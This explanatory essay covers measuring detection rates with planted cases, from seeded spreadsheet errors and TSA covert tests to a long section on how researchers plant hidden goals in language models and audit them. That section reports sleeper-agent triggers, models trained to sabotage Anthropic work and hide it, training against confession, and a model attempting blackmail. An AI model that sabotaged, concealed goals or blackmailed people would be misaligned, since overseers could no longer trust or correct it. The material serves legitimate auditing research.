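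Aurigemma and Panko avoided seeding by using spreadsheets that business students had built from a written description of a company. They tested two tools, Excel's built-in error check and a product called Spreadsheet Professional, on 44 of these spreadsheets, which contained 97 errors the students had made by accident. The test favoured the tools, because participants already knew where the errors were and only had to judge whether each tool had flagged them usefully, giving it the benefit of any doubt. Even so, both tools were "almost useless". People who inspected the spreadsheets without the tools found errors about as often as people in earlier studies had found seeded ones.

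The detectability ratio therefore seems to have been near 1 for human inspectors, but it may have been close to zero for the tools. The comparison is rough because both the spreadsheets and the tools differed from those in the seeded studies. The types of error may explain the difference. Aurigemma and Panko point out that the earlier studies included few errors of subject knowledge and few cases in which the builder had left out a necessary step, and that an error in planning a formula is less likely to leave a trace than an error in typing it. A tool that looks for irregular cells is unlikely to flag a formula that is consistent but wrong, whereas a person who understands the accounts may notice it.

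A ratio measured for one search method therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, even when both methods look for the same errors.

### Bugs written by language models

Language models can now produce many bugs, both on request and by accident, so researchers can compare the two kinds. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 work on 128 code repositories. In one condition, they told it to introduce a subtle bug. In the other, they told it to add a new feature without breaking anything, and kept the result if at least one existing test failed.

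They then measured how often three models could repair the bugs. For comparison, they included bugs that other researchers had made by undoing human programmers' edits.

| Model making the repair | Undone human edits | Intentional model bugs | Unintentional model bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 68.7% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

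If we treat repair as the search and unintentional bugs as the natural cases, the ratio is about 0.76 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.79 for GPT-5, which means both models did worse on the unintentional bugs than on the deliberate ones. GPT-4o, the weakest of the three, did better on the unintentional bugs, with a ratio of about 1.4 on the same two sets.

The ratio also depends on which bugs are used as the natural cases. If they are the undone human edits, the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4 rises to about 1.16, and the intentional bugs become harder than the natural ones. The intentional bugs might be too hard for estimating how many bugs human programmers have left in a program, and they might be too easy for estimating how many an AI agent has left.

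The unintentional bugs also came from much larger changes, which averaged 4,376 tokens (short pieces of text) and 4.2 files, compared with 435 tokens and 1.3 files for intentional bugs. Part of the difference in difficulty may reflect how much code the repairing model had to work through. Comparing intentional and unintentional bugs of similar size would show whether intention itself makes a difference.

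The prompt also shaped the intentional bugs. It suggested several ways to make a bug subtle, many involving data that different parts of a program share and modify. Most of the intentional bugs were errors in tracking a program's state or unintended changes to shared data. The unintentional bugs were spread more evenly across types, in proportions closer to those in human-written code. A language model can easily produce a thousand planted bugs, but if they all come from one prompt, they may still reflect one person's idea of a hard bug.

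These figures measure repair rather than detection. Every bug in the experiment had already caused a test to fail, and the repairing model received a description of the problem. The collection excludes bugs that no existing test caught, although a calibration exercise would most need to represent those.

Bugs that are harder to repair can even be easier to detect. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023) points out that changing code in many places can make a bug easier for a trained bug detector to detect, because the code as a whole looks different. The large accidental changes that were hardest for Claude Sonnet 4 to repair might therefore be easier to detect than the small deliberate ones, in which case the detectability ratio for a trained detector would be above 1.

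## Covert tests of people and organisations

A test suite runs the same way whether or not somebody has planted faults in the program, but a person may notice a test. An airport screener who recognises the colleague carrying a fake bomb will probably search his bag more carefully than a stranger's. The recorded catch rate will then be higher than the screener's rate against real bombers. Recognition can therefore push the detectability ratio below 1 even if the fake bomb is a perfect copy of a real one.

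The size of the error depends on how often searchers recognise planted cases. Suppose they recognise a share k of them and catch those at rate a, and catch the rest at rate u. The organisers observe an overall catch rate of

c = k × a + (1 − k) × u.

They want to know u, the rate on cases that the searcher takes to be real. Even if they know nothing about a, it must be between 0 and 1, so u must lie between (c − k) / (1 − k) and c / (1 − k). If searchers recognise 3% of the planted cases, these limits are only about three percentage points apart. If searchers recognise half and the observed catch rate is 60%, u could be as low as 20%.

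### Actors who visit doctors

Companies hire mystery shoppers to pose as customers and report on the service. Health researchers use a more carefully measured version, sending "standardised patients" to visit doctors unannounced and describe the same illness in the same way each time. Because the researchers scripted the illness, they can count how many doctors diagnose it.

Most of the preparation goes into making the patients convincing and consistent. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a study of online doctors in China, trained ten people from a college for a week to describe hives or childhood diarrhoea. It excluded medical students because their knowledge might have influenced the doctors. *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*, a study in Pakistan, avoided professional actors. It trained 32 members of the public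 over two months and kept 23.

*The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* reports 97 visits to clinics in rural China by patients following a diabetes script. Doctors gave a diagnosis in 92 visits, and 80% of those diagnoses were diabetes, so they caught it in about 76% of all 97 visits. On average, the doctors covered only about five of the 29 recommended questions and examinations. They may have reached the right diagnosis because the script described a recognisable case, and they might do worse with less typical symptoms.

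Doctors seem to recognise few of these patients. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, found three reports that gave a recognition rate, and it was about 3%. Recognition that rare would hardly affect the catch rate, even if it completely changed how a doctor behaved. If the recognition rate was the same in the Chinese clinics, the catch rate on visits that doctors took to be genuine was between 76% and 79%.

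The recognition rate is less certain. The telemedicine researchers recorded it as zero because no doctor voiced any suspicion, but a doctor might suspect a patient and say nothing. If doctors in the rural clinics had silently recognised 20% of the visits, the limits would widen to 70% and 95%.

Doctors often know that a test is coming, though not when. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, report that 59 of 64 providers at practices in New Jersey volunteered for visits from fake patients. *Simulation-based education* notes that a clinician may have consented months earlier and still feel betrayed on learning that a patient was fake. A doctor who expects a fake patient at some point might take more care with everyone. Real and fake patients would then get the same extra attention, so the catch rate would be accurate for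 the study period but too high for ordinary practice afterwards.

The diabetes visits give no false alarm rate. To measure one, researchers would have to send people whose scripts describe no disease.

### Announced and blind laboratory tests

Laboratories take proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples whose contents the organisers know. In an announced test, the analysts know that the sample is a test but not what it contains. In a blind test, they think it is part of their ordinary work.

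Announced tests can overstate a laboratory's routine accuracy. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although they would analyse an ordinary sample once. Suppose random error puts a single measurement outside the permitted range 13% of the time. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average of four measurements falls outside it only about 0.3% of the time, so the test would greatly understate the laboratory's error rate on ordinary samples.

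People also tend to change their behaviour when they know somebody is evaluating them, a tendency called the Hawthorne effect. The same paper cites anecdotal evidence that some laboratories stop their other work during a test and recalibrate their instruments.

Forensic laboratories must take proficiency tests to keep their accreditation, and most of these are announced. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that commercial vendors prepare most of them, and that they differ from casework in packaging, paperwork and distribution. Scholars have also criticised the tests as too easy, so high scores on announced tests may reflect easier samples as well as extra care. An organiser can separate the two causes by sending a laboratory the same sample twice, once announced and once disguised as routine work. Any consistent difference in error rates must then come from how the laboratory treats the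 sample.

A disguised sample must go through the whole process without attracting attention. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center arranged this in six sections, including toxicology, firearms and fingerprints. Staff first studied how each section normally receives evidence. Quality staff then made up cases and submitted them in the same way, so the analysts did not know which cases were planted. Because a fake case passes through every stage, the test can catch errors in handling and paperwork that an announced test would miss.

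### Screeners who know the tester

Airport security offers close to the ideal comparison because different groups of testers have run the same tests. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at about 440 airports. For years, it measured performance partly by having local officials send role players through checkpoints with prohibited items.

*Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how TSA checked those results. TSA hired a contractor to run the same type of test at 40 airports where local staff had already run it. Screeners did worse against the contractor's testers, and TSA officials concluded that the local tests had probably overstated performance. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said they had trouble finding role players whom screeners wouldn't recognise.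 One smaller airport relied on new hires, the National Guard and staff from other federal agencies.

Testers can give themselves away even when the screeners don't know them. Zenko notes in *How Not to Red Team* that testers who work for the government may look or act like government employees while they wait in line. Some may want the screeners to succeed and unconsciously make the test easier, and others may warn friends at the checkpoint.

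TSA later had teams from headquarters run the same scenarios as the local teams. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a second report under the same main title, compares the results of about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. In all three six-month periods, headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints than local teams did, and the gap exceeded the limit that TSA had set for reliable results. The rates are classified, so outsiders cannot calculate the size of the error.

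The auditors also watched 22 of these tests. Screeners passed every local test that the auditors watched and failed many headquarters tests. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said he and his colleagues often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag.

Recognition may not explain the whole gap. About 80 local teams assembled their own threat items, partly from materials they bought themselves, and TSA officials said that differences between items can make them easier or harder to detect. However, local and headquarters results for checked baggage agreed within TSA's limit. Poorly built items should have affected those results too, whereas someone screening a suitcase has less chance to recognise its owner. Recognition therefore explains the pattern somewhat better, though the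 pattern doesn't prove it.

TSA's Inspection office, which runs a separate programme of covert tests, tries to prevent screeners from recognising its testers or test items. Testers may not return to an airport within a set period, and analysts exclude a result if the screener has faced the same item before. These rules limit which airports and screeners the office can use for further tests, so it can't simply repeat a test until it has enough data.

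### Attacks that the testers choose

In a penetration test, an organisation lets testers attack its defences to find out whether they can get through. The testers choose how to attack, so their success rate depends on their choices as well as on the defences.

The best-known figures come from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Inspector General's tests in 2015. ABC News reported that airport screeners failed 67 of 70 tests. In one, a tester set off a metal detector, and the screener who patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. The official results are classified, but government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*.

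Three detections in 70 tests give a catch rate of about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 12% if the tests were independent. Tests at the same airport may share causes of failure, which would widen the interval. The widening may be small, because Roth (2015), testifying to the Senate as Inspector General in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, said that the results were consistent across all eight airports tested.

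A larger problem is that the interval applies only to attacks like the ones the auditors tried. As with easy and hard software faults, the average catch rate depends on the mix of attacks. If a checkpoint catches 90% of guns in bags and 10% of explosives taped to the body, auditors who try equal numbers of each will measure a catch rate of 50%, while auditors who use taped explosives nine times in ten will measure 18%. To estimate the catch rate for real attackers, the auditors would need to know how often real attackers use each method.

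Tests that concentrate on weaknesses may be more realistic than an even mixture, since real attackers also look for weak points, but only if attackers and testers find the same ones. Inspection officials told GAO that they base scenarios on current intelligence about threats, which should bring the tests closer to real plots. They also said that they generally don't test weaknesses they already understand well. A real attacker might use those weaknesses, so leaving them out could make the measured catch rate too high.

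Inspection now uses a tool to pick airports at random from different regions and size groups. In one scenario, it ran 280 tests of whether explosive devices in carry-on bags could get past the checkpoint. Because the airports are picked at random, Inspection can estimate how often screeners at comparable airports would catch that kind of device.

How much a test result shows depends on the testers' skill. Roth said that the 2015 testers were auditors without special knowledge or training. If untrained auditors get through almost every time, trained attackers using similar methods probably would too, so a low catch rate is strong evidence of a problem. A high catch rate would have been much weaker evidence that screening worked. However, real attackers may be more nervous than auditors, who don't risk prison or death, and an alert screener might notice.

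Later results are even less precise. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, quoted an unnamed source who said that checkpoints had failed more than half the time in new tests, and that 80% was "in the ballpark". The official summary, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), confirms that the testers found vulnerabilities in screener performance and equipment but gives no rate. The source called the result an improvement on 2015, but the failure rate could also have fallen because the testers chose easier attacks, and the public cannot check which attacks they used.

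CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (March 2026) reports that another round of covert tests raised serious concerns about screening procedures. The investigators questioned whether the scanners were good enough to justify a 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on. DHS restricted one key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. Penetration tests are mainly useful for finding weaknesses that somebody can fix, so the restriction removed much of the value of the testing, even if it was sound.

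### Simulated phishing

Companies can run a cheap penetration test on their own staff by sending them fake phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into opening a link or giving away a password. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long field study in which researchers sent more than 13,000 of these emails. Each employee received at most ten, never with the same template twice, and the researchers designed the study to limit the risk of employees warning one another.

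Even with 13,000 emails, the failure rate depends on what the emails look like. The researchers ranked their templates by how often they succeeded and recorded whether each was personalised, urgent or apparently from inside the company. A company that switched from convincing templates to one about a raffle for all employees might report an improvement even though its staff were no better at spotting phishing.

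The tests also change how people respond to later ones. The researchers sent a message that identified the simulation, explained the warning signs and directed the employee to mandatory training. They sent the first round in January, before any mandatory training, to establish a baseline. Rates from later in the year come from employees who had practice and instruction, so they may not apply to a company without such a programme.

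Organisers of a phishing test must also decide what counts as a catch. An employee who never opens the email avoids clicking without having detected anything, so the share of employees who report the email to the security department is closer to a catch rate than the share who don't click.

Fake emails are better suited to comparing training methods. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment in which Jensen and colleagues gave 355 students and staff at a university different kinds of training, or none, and sent them a fake request for their passwords ten days later. People given mindfulness training were less likely to fall for it than those given additional rule-based training or no training. The comparison is fair for that email even if people would fall for a real attack at a quite different rate.

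### Rare targets and false weapons on the screen

Even if nobody recognises a planted case, planting can change how well people search, because it makes targets more common. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials and 30% when they appeared in 1% of trials.

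Real searches usually resemble the second condition. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have also found the effect in radiologists and TSA officers, so training does not remove it.

Part of the explanation is that people become more reluctant to report a target when they rarely see one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that false alarms fall along with correct detections, and that searchers decide more quickly that nothing is there. In a simple model, a searcher flags an item if her suspicion exceeds a threshold, which she raises when targets are rare. Her suspicion is higher on average for targets than for clean items. If it is normally distributed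 with the same spread for both, raising the threshold by about 0.95 standard deviations increases misses from 7% to 30%. If she wrongly flagged 10% of clean items before, she would now flag only about 1.3%.

Eye-movement studies show that searchers also look at fewer objects when targets are rare. A searcher who never looks at the weapon can't report it, however low her threshold is, so the threshold explains only some of the misses.

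Many airports deliberately make threats appear more common by using threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of real passengers' bags. Screeners are expected to spot these false weapons, and the system records where it put each one so that it can score every screener. Airports use the technique both to improve detection and to identify officers who perform poorly, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). SAGE's false radar targets had the same two purposes.

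The two purposes conflict when organisers want to know how well people search without planted cases. Suppose screeners catch 93% of weapons while false ones appear often, but only 70% after the airport stops showing them. If they then find 70 real weapons, the old rate implies that there were about 75, when there were really 100. The detectability ratio is 0.75, even if the false weapons look exactly like real ones. The 93% rate would have been accurate for real weapons that arrived while false ones were still appearing, because screeners would have been equally alert to both.

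Unrealistic images can add a further error. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some projected weapons have visual artefacts or appear in implausible situations. A screener who learns to spot the artefacts may score well without getting better at finding weapons.

Organisers also affect the score when they choose the images. According to GAO's 2016 report, TSA may replace an image that screeners nearly always detect with a harder one, and may review an image they often miss in case it is unrealistically difficult. This is sensible for training, but it makes the average score depend partly on how TSA maintains its collection. The score may fall simply because the new images are harder.

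Planting targets does not always improve a search. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on the searchers' answers, increased detection. It also increased false alarms, so organisers who use it need to measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate again. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases to breast screening did not improve detection over double screening.

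An organiser who only wants to measure the catch rate can limit the disturbance by planting very few cases. In breast screening, adding one planted cancer per 1,000 images would raise the frequency of cancers by roughly a quarter to a third, which may be too small a change to affect the readers much. At that rate, the organiser would need 29,000 images to plant the 29 cases needed to support a catch rate of 90%. A busy screening programme might manage that, but a team that audited 20 AI models a year, with one planted model in every ten, would need more than 14 years to plant 29.

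## How hidden goals are planted in language models

Nobody can write a hidden goal directly into a network, so builders choose training data they expect to produce the goal, train a model on it and test the result. The methods differ mainly in what the data contains and when the training takes place.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

The best-known early models with planted hidden goals are the sleeper agents that researchers built in 2024. According to Anthropic, these models respond to cues in the prompt that stand for training or deployment, and they "defect" (do something dangerous) when the deployment cue appears.

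A builder can make such a model by fine-tuning it on two sets of example conversations. In the first set, the prompt contains a cue, such as a particular date, and the answer includes the dangerous behaviour. In the second, the cue is missing and the answer is harmless. The model learns to misbehave only after the cue, so it passes any test that leaves the cue out. The 2024 models kept their behaviour through later safety training. But this kind of training need not give the model a reason to misbehave, so the result may be more like the model that answers wrongly for anyone called Alice than like a schemer.

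### Teaching by example and by description

Transcript distillation plants a behaviour in a model by training it on example conversations. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues took a version of Claude that does not refuse harmful requests, described the behaviour to it, and told it to play a fictional model called PRISM-4. Another model wrote 3,000 scenarios, including borderline ones where the behaviour should not appear, and held two-turn conversations with PRISM-4. The researchers added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the trained model would behave normally in other contexts. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to reproduce the assistant's side of all 6,000 conversations. The fine-tuned model shows the behaviour even when its prompt does not describe it.

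Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the target model on descriptions of the behaviour. A language model first writes a fictional history in which researchers discover the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4, together with about ten key facts. A second model expands this material into 40,000 documents, and the builders train the target model to predict their text. When the builders later tell the target that it is PRISM-4, without mentioning the behaviour, it acts as the documents describe. *AuditBench* uses both methods for every behaviour. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) repeated the document method for four of the behaviours.

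Both methods attach the behaviour to a named character. The target model may have acquired a goal, or it may be playing that character when given the name. A high rate of the behaviour is consistent with either explanation.

### Distilling an instruction into the weights

A builder can also start with a model that misbehaves on instruction and then make the instruction unnecessary. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues used this method to build three models that sabotage work at Anthropic, starting from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra knowledge of the company's internal work.

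1. They gave the model a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) telling it to sabotage Anthropic.
2. They gave it realistic tasks from inside the company and let it plan in a private scratchpad before answering.
3. They deleted the system prompt and the scratchpad from the record.
4. They fine-tuned the model on what remained.

In one training example, the user asks for a routine code fix, and the model deletes a directory of test data and labels the command as a clean-up. The fine-tuned model learns to do this without being told to. For tasks unrelated to Anthropic, the researchers generated the training answers without the sabotage prompt, so that the model would learn to sabotage only tasks related to Anthropic. They also gave one saboteur a motive by training it on documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing severe safety violations.

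Deleting the instruction did not remove every sign of it. When the researchers had one saboteur continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", outside its usual role as an assistant, it described a plan to put vulnerabilities and backdoors into Anthropic's systems. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may be "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the trait isn't stated in them.

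### Mixing the behaviour into post-training

All these methods add a separate stage after a model has finished its ordinary training. A model that came to scheme on its own would have acquired its goal along with everything else it learned. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate this more closely in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting behaviours during post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

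They used a small version of OLMo 2, whose training data are public, and reran one stage of its original training. In that stage, called direct preference optimisation, each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer relatively more likely. The researchers considered four ways to change these examples:

- swap the labels, so that the rejected answer becomes the preferred one;
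- rewrite existing answers;
- bring in relevant examples from other datasets;
- generate new pairs of answers.

Researchers planted a preference for Italian food by rewriting training examples, a fixation on submarines by adding outside examples, and false beliefs about baking cakes by adding new pairs. Each model learned its quirk while it was learning to be an assistant. This is more realistic than training the quirk in a separate stage at the end, although somebody still chose the quirk and put it into the data. The method requires the original training data, which few developers publish.

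### A worked example

Anthropic used both documents and training on behaviour to plant a hidden goal in the model for its auditing game. It wanted the model to act in whatever ways the model had learned reward models (the automatic graders used in training) rate highly, even when users would not want this.

The builders began by inventing 52 errors that reward models might make. One was giving higher scores to Python code that broke the language's usual naming style, and another was penalising any answer that advised seeing a doctor. Language models then wrote documents about these errors, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, many of which referred to a fictional Oxford study. The builders trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents. At this point the model had learned about the errors but did not exploit them noticeably more than before.

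Next, the builders set five errors aside and trained the model to exploit the other 47. They prompted the model to write answers that exploited those 47, and discarded every conversation in which any of the five could have come up. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining conversations, then used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Their simulated grader gave higher scores to answers that exploited the 47 errors, and neither raised nor lowered scores for exploiting the five.

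Finally, they tested the model on the five errors that it had never received a reward for exploiting. For each error, they measured

exploitation rate = answers that exploit the error / answers in which it could apply.

The average rate for five of the errors rose substantially during training on the other 47. One of the five was a supposed preference for poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself. If 40 of 100 poems ended that way, the rate for that error would be 40%.

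A second test used errors that were not among the 52. The builders showed the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered preference of reward models, such as a preference for needless blocks of code. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer fit the preference. For comparison, they used articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. The original Haiku and the model trained only on documents responded about the same way to both kinds of article. The finished model's answers were more likely to fit a preference if the article attributed it to reward models.

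### A goal or a habit

Testing the model on its 47 trained behaviours cannot show whether it has a goal, because a model with 47 separate habits would perform them all, and so would a model that aims to please reward models. The two would differ only on behaviours that nobody trained, which is why the builders held five back from training. Under Anthropic's definition, a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across many settings, including settings outside its training.

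The builders also trained a model without the documents, keeping the rest of the training the same, and it showed much less of the untrained behaviour. What the original model learned about reward models therefore seems to connect the 47 trained behaviours to the five held back. Results were similar when the builders held back two other sets of five.

Because the definition concerns only behaviour, a model can meet it without representing the goal internally or making plans. The model might instead have learned a broader habit of doing whatever reward models are said to like. The documents also describe AI systems that behave in these ways, so training may have taught the model to imitate them. The comparison with mathematicians makes general suggestibility less likely but does not rule out either explanation. The tests also do not show that the model behaves well now in order to get something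 later, as a schemer would.

Builders also can't assume that this generalisation will happen. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents and compared two ways of teaching it to exploit the errors. Training on pairs of better and worse answers generalised better to errors held out of training than fine-tuning on good examples alone. A builder who tested only the trained errors could have mistaken a collection of habits for a hidden goal.

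### Training against confession

Models with newly planted goals often admit their behaviour. Before it was trained to conceal its goal, the Llama replication gave an efficiency figure as both a percentage and odds while explaining photosynthesis. When the user asked why, it said that reward models are biased towards this format and cited the fictional Oxford study. An auditor could find such a goal just by asking, but a competent schemer would presumably not admit to its goal, so builders add a stage that trains the model not to confess.

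For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues had an automated questioner interrogate a Claude model that was playing PRISM-4. The questioner used direct questions, role play and tricks, and sometimes forced the answer to begin with words such as "Secret goal description". A classifier identified the confessions, and another model rewrote them to remove anything that revealed the behaviour. The researchers then trained the models with planted behaviours in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also used the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid, and reduced confessions further. Both methods included 1,000 demonstrations of the planted behaviour so that the models would not lose it while learning to hide it.

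How much a model needs this stage depends on how its builders planted the behaviour. Before this stage, all the document-trained models in *AuditBench* confessed frequently, but most of the transcript-trained ones did not confess reliably. One likely reason is that the Claude model that produced the transcripts had been instructed to deny having the behaviour.

Anthropic made concealment part of the goal. One of the 47 trained errors was that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour. A model that seeks high scores therefore has a reason not to admit this. However, Anthropic also rewarded concealment directly, so the model's concealment is poor evidence that it worked out the advantage of hiding. Anthropic acknowledges that deliberately teaching concealment may be unrealistic.

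After this training, the model in the Llama replication answered the same photosynthesis question differently, saying only that it found the odds format helpful. Its confession rate fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret. But this shows only that the model withholds a particular admission under the kinds of questioning the builders tried.

### Checking that the plant took

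If training failed to plant the behaviour in a model, an audit that correctly found nothing would be counted as a miss. Builders therefore measure how often the behaviour appears on prompts held out of training and compare that rate with the original model's. In *AuditBench*, every planted model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did, even after being trained not to confess to it.

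For triggered behaviour, the rate without the trigger matters too. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted demographic biases in medical models, including a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient is a woman. They tested each model on cases that differed only in whether the trigger was present. A model that gave this diagnosis to everybody would score perfectly on the women, so the cases without the trigger are needed to show that its diagnosis doesn't depend on the patient's sex. Szablewski and colleagues checked for leakage by giving their trained models unrelated prompts. The quirk appeared in 0.14% of answers on average, and in at most 1% for any model.

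When a model is meant to behave well only under observation, its builders compare how it behaves when the prompt says someone is watching and when the prompt doesn't. One model, instructed to advance American interests, tried to blackmail an executive in 60% of unobserved runs and 40% of observed ones. It was somewhat sensitive to being watched, but it attempted blackmail too often under observation to be considered a competent deceiver.

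Treutlein and colleagues also compared the saboteurs with benign fine-tuned models. When they counted any flaw that might be subtle sabotage, even the benign models scored above zero, so some of the saboteurs' flaws may have been ordinary errors. Only the saboteurs committed flagrant sabotage, including some on coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which the builders had not intended.

Capability tests show whether planting damaged the model in other ways. The saboteurs did about as well as the benign models on several standard benchmarks. But Wang and colleagues tested a set of planted models released by other researchers and found that chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's score. The builders had trained these models to give yes-or-no answers about buying a car, and one could no longer give any reason for its answer. Wang and colleagues also reviewed eleven earlier works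 on planted models. All eleven reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only four fully reported tests of general knowledge, and none fully reported chat quality.

One remedy that they propose is to average the weights of the planted model with those of the original:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights.

At q = 1 the model keeps the full planted change, and at q = 0 it is the original model. The builder looks for a value in between that preserves the planted behaviour and undoes most of the damage.

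Some damage comes from mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for oddities they had not planted, and found that in about a fifth of them the model went on to invent the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO. This happened because, on average, 11% of the training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate fell from 66% of responses to under 1%. Without the scan, auditors might have spent their time on a fault unrelated to the hidden behaviour.

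### Worst-case, natural and constructed models

Even a successfully planted goal can't support every kind of conclusion. Researchers distinguish three types of planted model by what they want to learn from them.

Worst-case models, such as sleeper agents and the *AuditBench* models, are designed to be as hard as possible for a safety method to handle. Researchers create natural models by making a plausible change to an ordinary training process, such as rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good to a monitor, and observing what develops. For constructed models, such as Apollo Research's model trained to scheme, researchers try to build the feared system directly, with training that no developer would use on a real product. Builders of worst-case and constructed models both train for the property they want, but a worst-case model only needs to be hard to catch, while a constructed one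 should behave like the feared system.

If a worst-case model is harder to catch than a naturally arising schemer, the detectability ratio r is above 1, and the catch rate gives a limit on how many cases a search misses. The limit depends on the planted case being strictly harder than the real one, and one critic objects that builders often merely hope it is. The critic considers this bad security practice and adds that a planted model can prove that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. A proponent of worst-case models replies that "hope" describes the method's aim, and that builders should have good reason to believe their case is harder.

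That is the right standard, but builders have to meet it separately for each search method. Training a model not to confess gives them reason to think it is harder to expose by questioning. But the traces of narrow fine-tuning that Sheshadri and colleagues warn about could make the same model easier to expose by reading its activations.

Natural models are the most likely to resemble real cases, but their builders don't know in advance whether a hidden goal will develop, so they have to search for one. A catch rate based on the goals they confirm would probably be too high, because those goals are likely to be the easier ones to find. Catch rates based on software faults that somebody has already found have the same problem.

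Constructed models are the best candidates for estimating how many schemers go undetected, because their builders know what they tried to plant and try to make the models resemble real schemers. The estimate would be more credible if several independent ways of building a schemer gave similar catch rates, although the constructed models could all differ from a real schemer in the same way. Medical researchers face a similar problem with mice bred to develop cancer. The mice are usually young and healthy, and their tumours often come from disabling a single gene, while human patients are often old and their tumours vary widely. Researchers can compare the mice with human patients, but nobody yet has a confirmed set of naturally arising schemers to compare with the constructed ones.

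## How often audits catch planted models

Three of the four teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game found the hidden goal, but this does not mean that an audit has a 75% chance of finding one, because the teams had different access. Anthropic gave the three successful teams the model and a representative sample of its training data, which is roughly what a developer's own auditors would have. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and read its answers.

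Anthropic included the fourth team to check that the model hid its goal well enough to make the game challenging. Above all, that team lacked the training data. The three successful teams all identified the goal by finding the small set of documents that described the graders' errors. Their techniques included examining the model's features and questioning it aggressively until it revealed secret information.

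The trainers graded each report on whether it identified the goal and the list of errors. They planted only one model, so the results show how hard that goal was to find but can't establish how often audits find hidden goals. The teams also varied in size and experience, so the game is weak evidence about which technique works best.

### Automated auditors

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can repeat it with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can measure how often they succeed. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers presented three such agents, each built for a different task.

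The first agent investigated the same planted model as the human teams. It could talk to the model, search the training data and use tools that read the model's activations. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and it tended to fixate on its early theories. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be too high for an unfamiliar model, because the researchers had also used this test to develop the agent.

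Running more agents helps only if somebody can recognise the right answer. If ten independent attempts each have a 13% chance of success, there is a 75% chance that at least one report is correct, but most of the ten would still be wrong.

The second agent wrote tests for behaviours the researchers specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Such tests are useful for checking a suspicion, but an auditor searching for unknown goals does not know which test to write.

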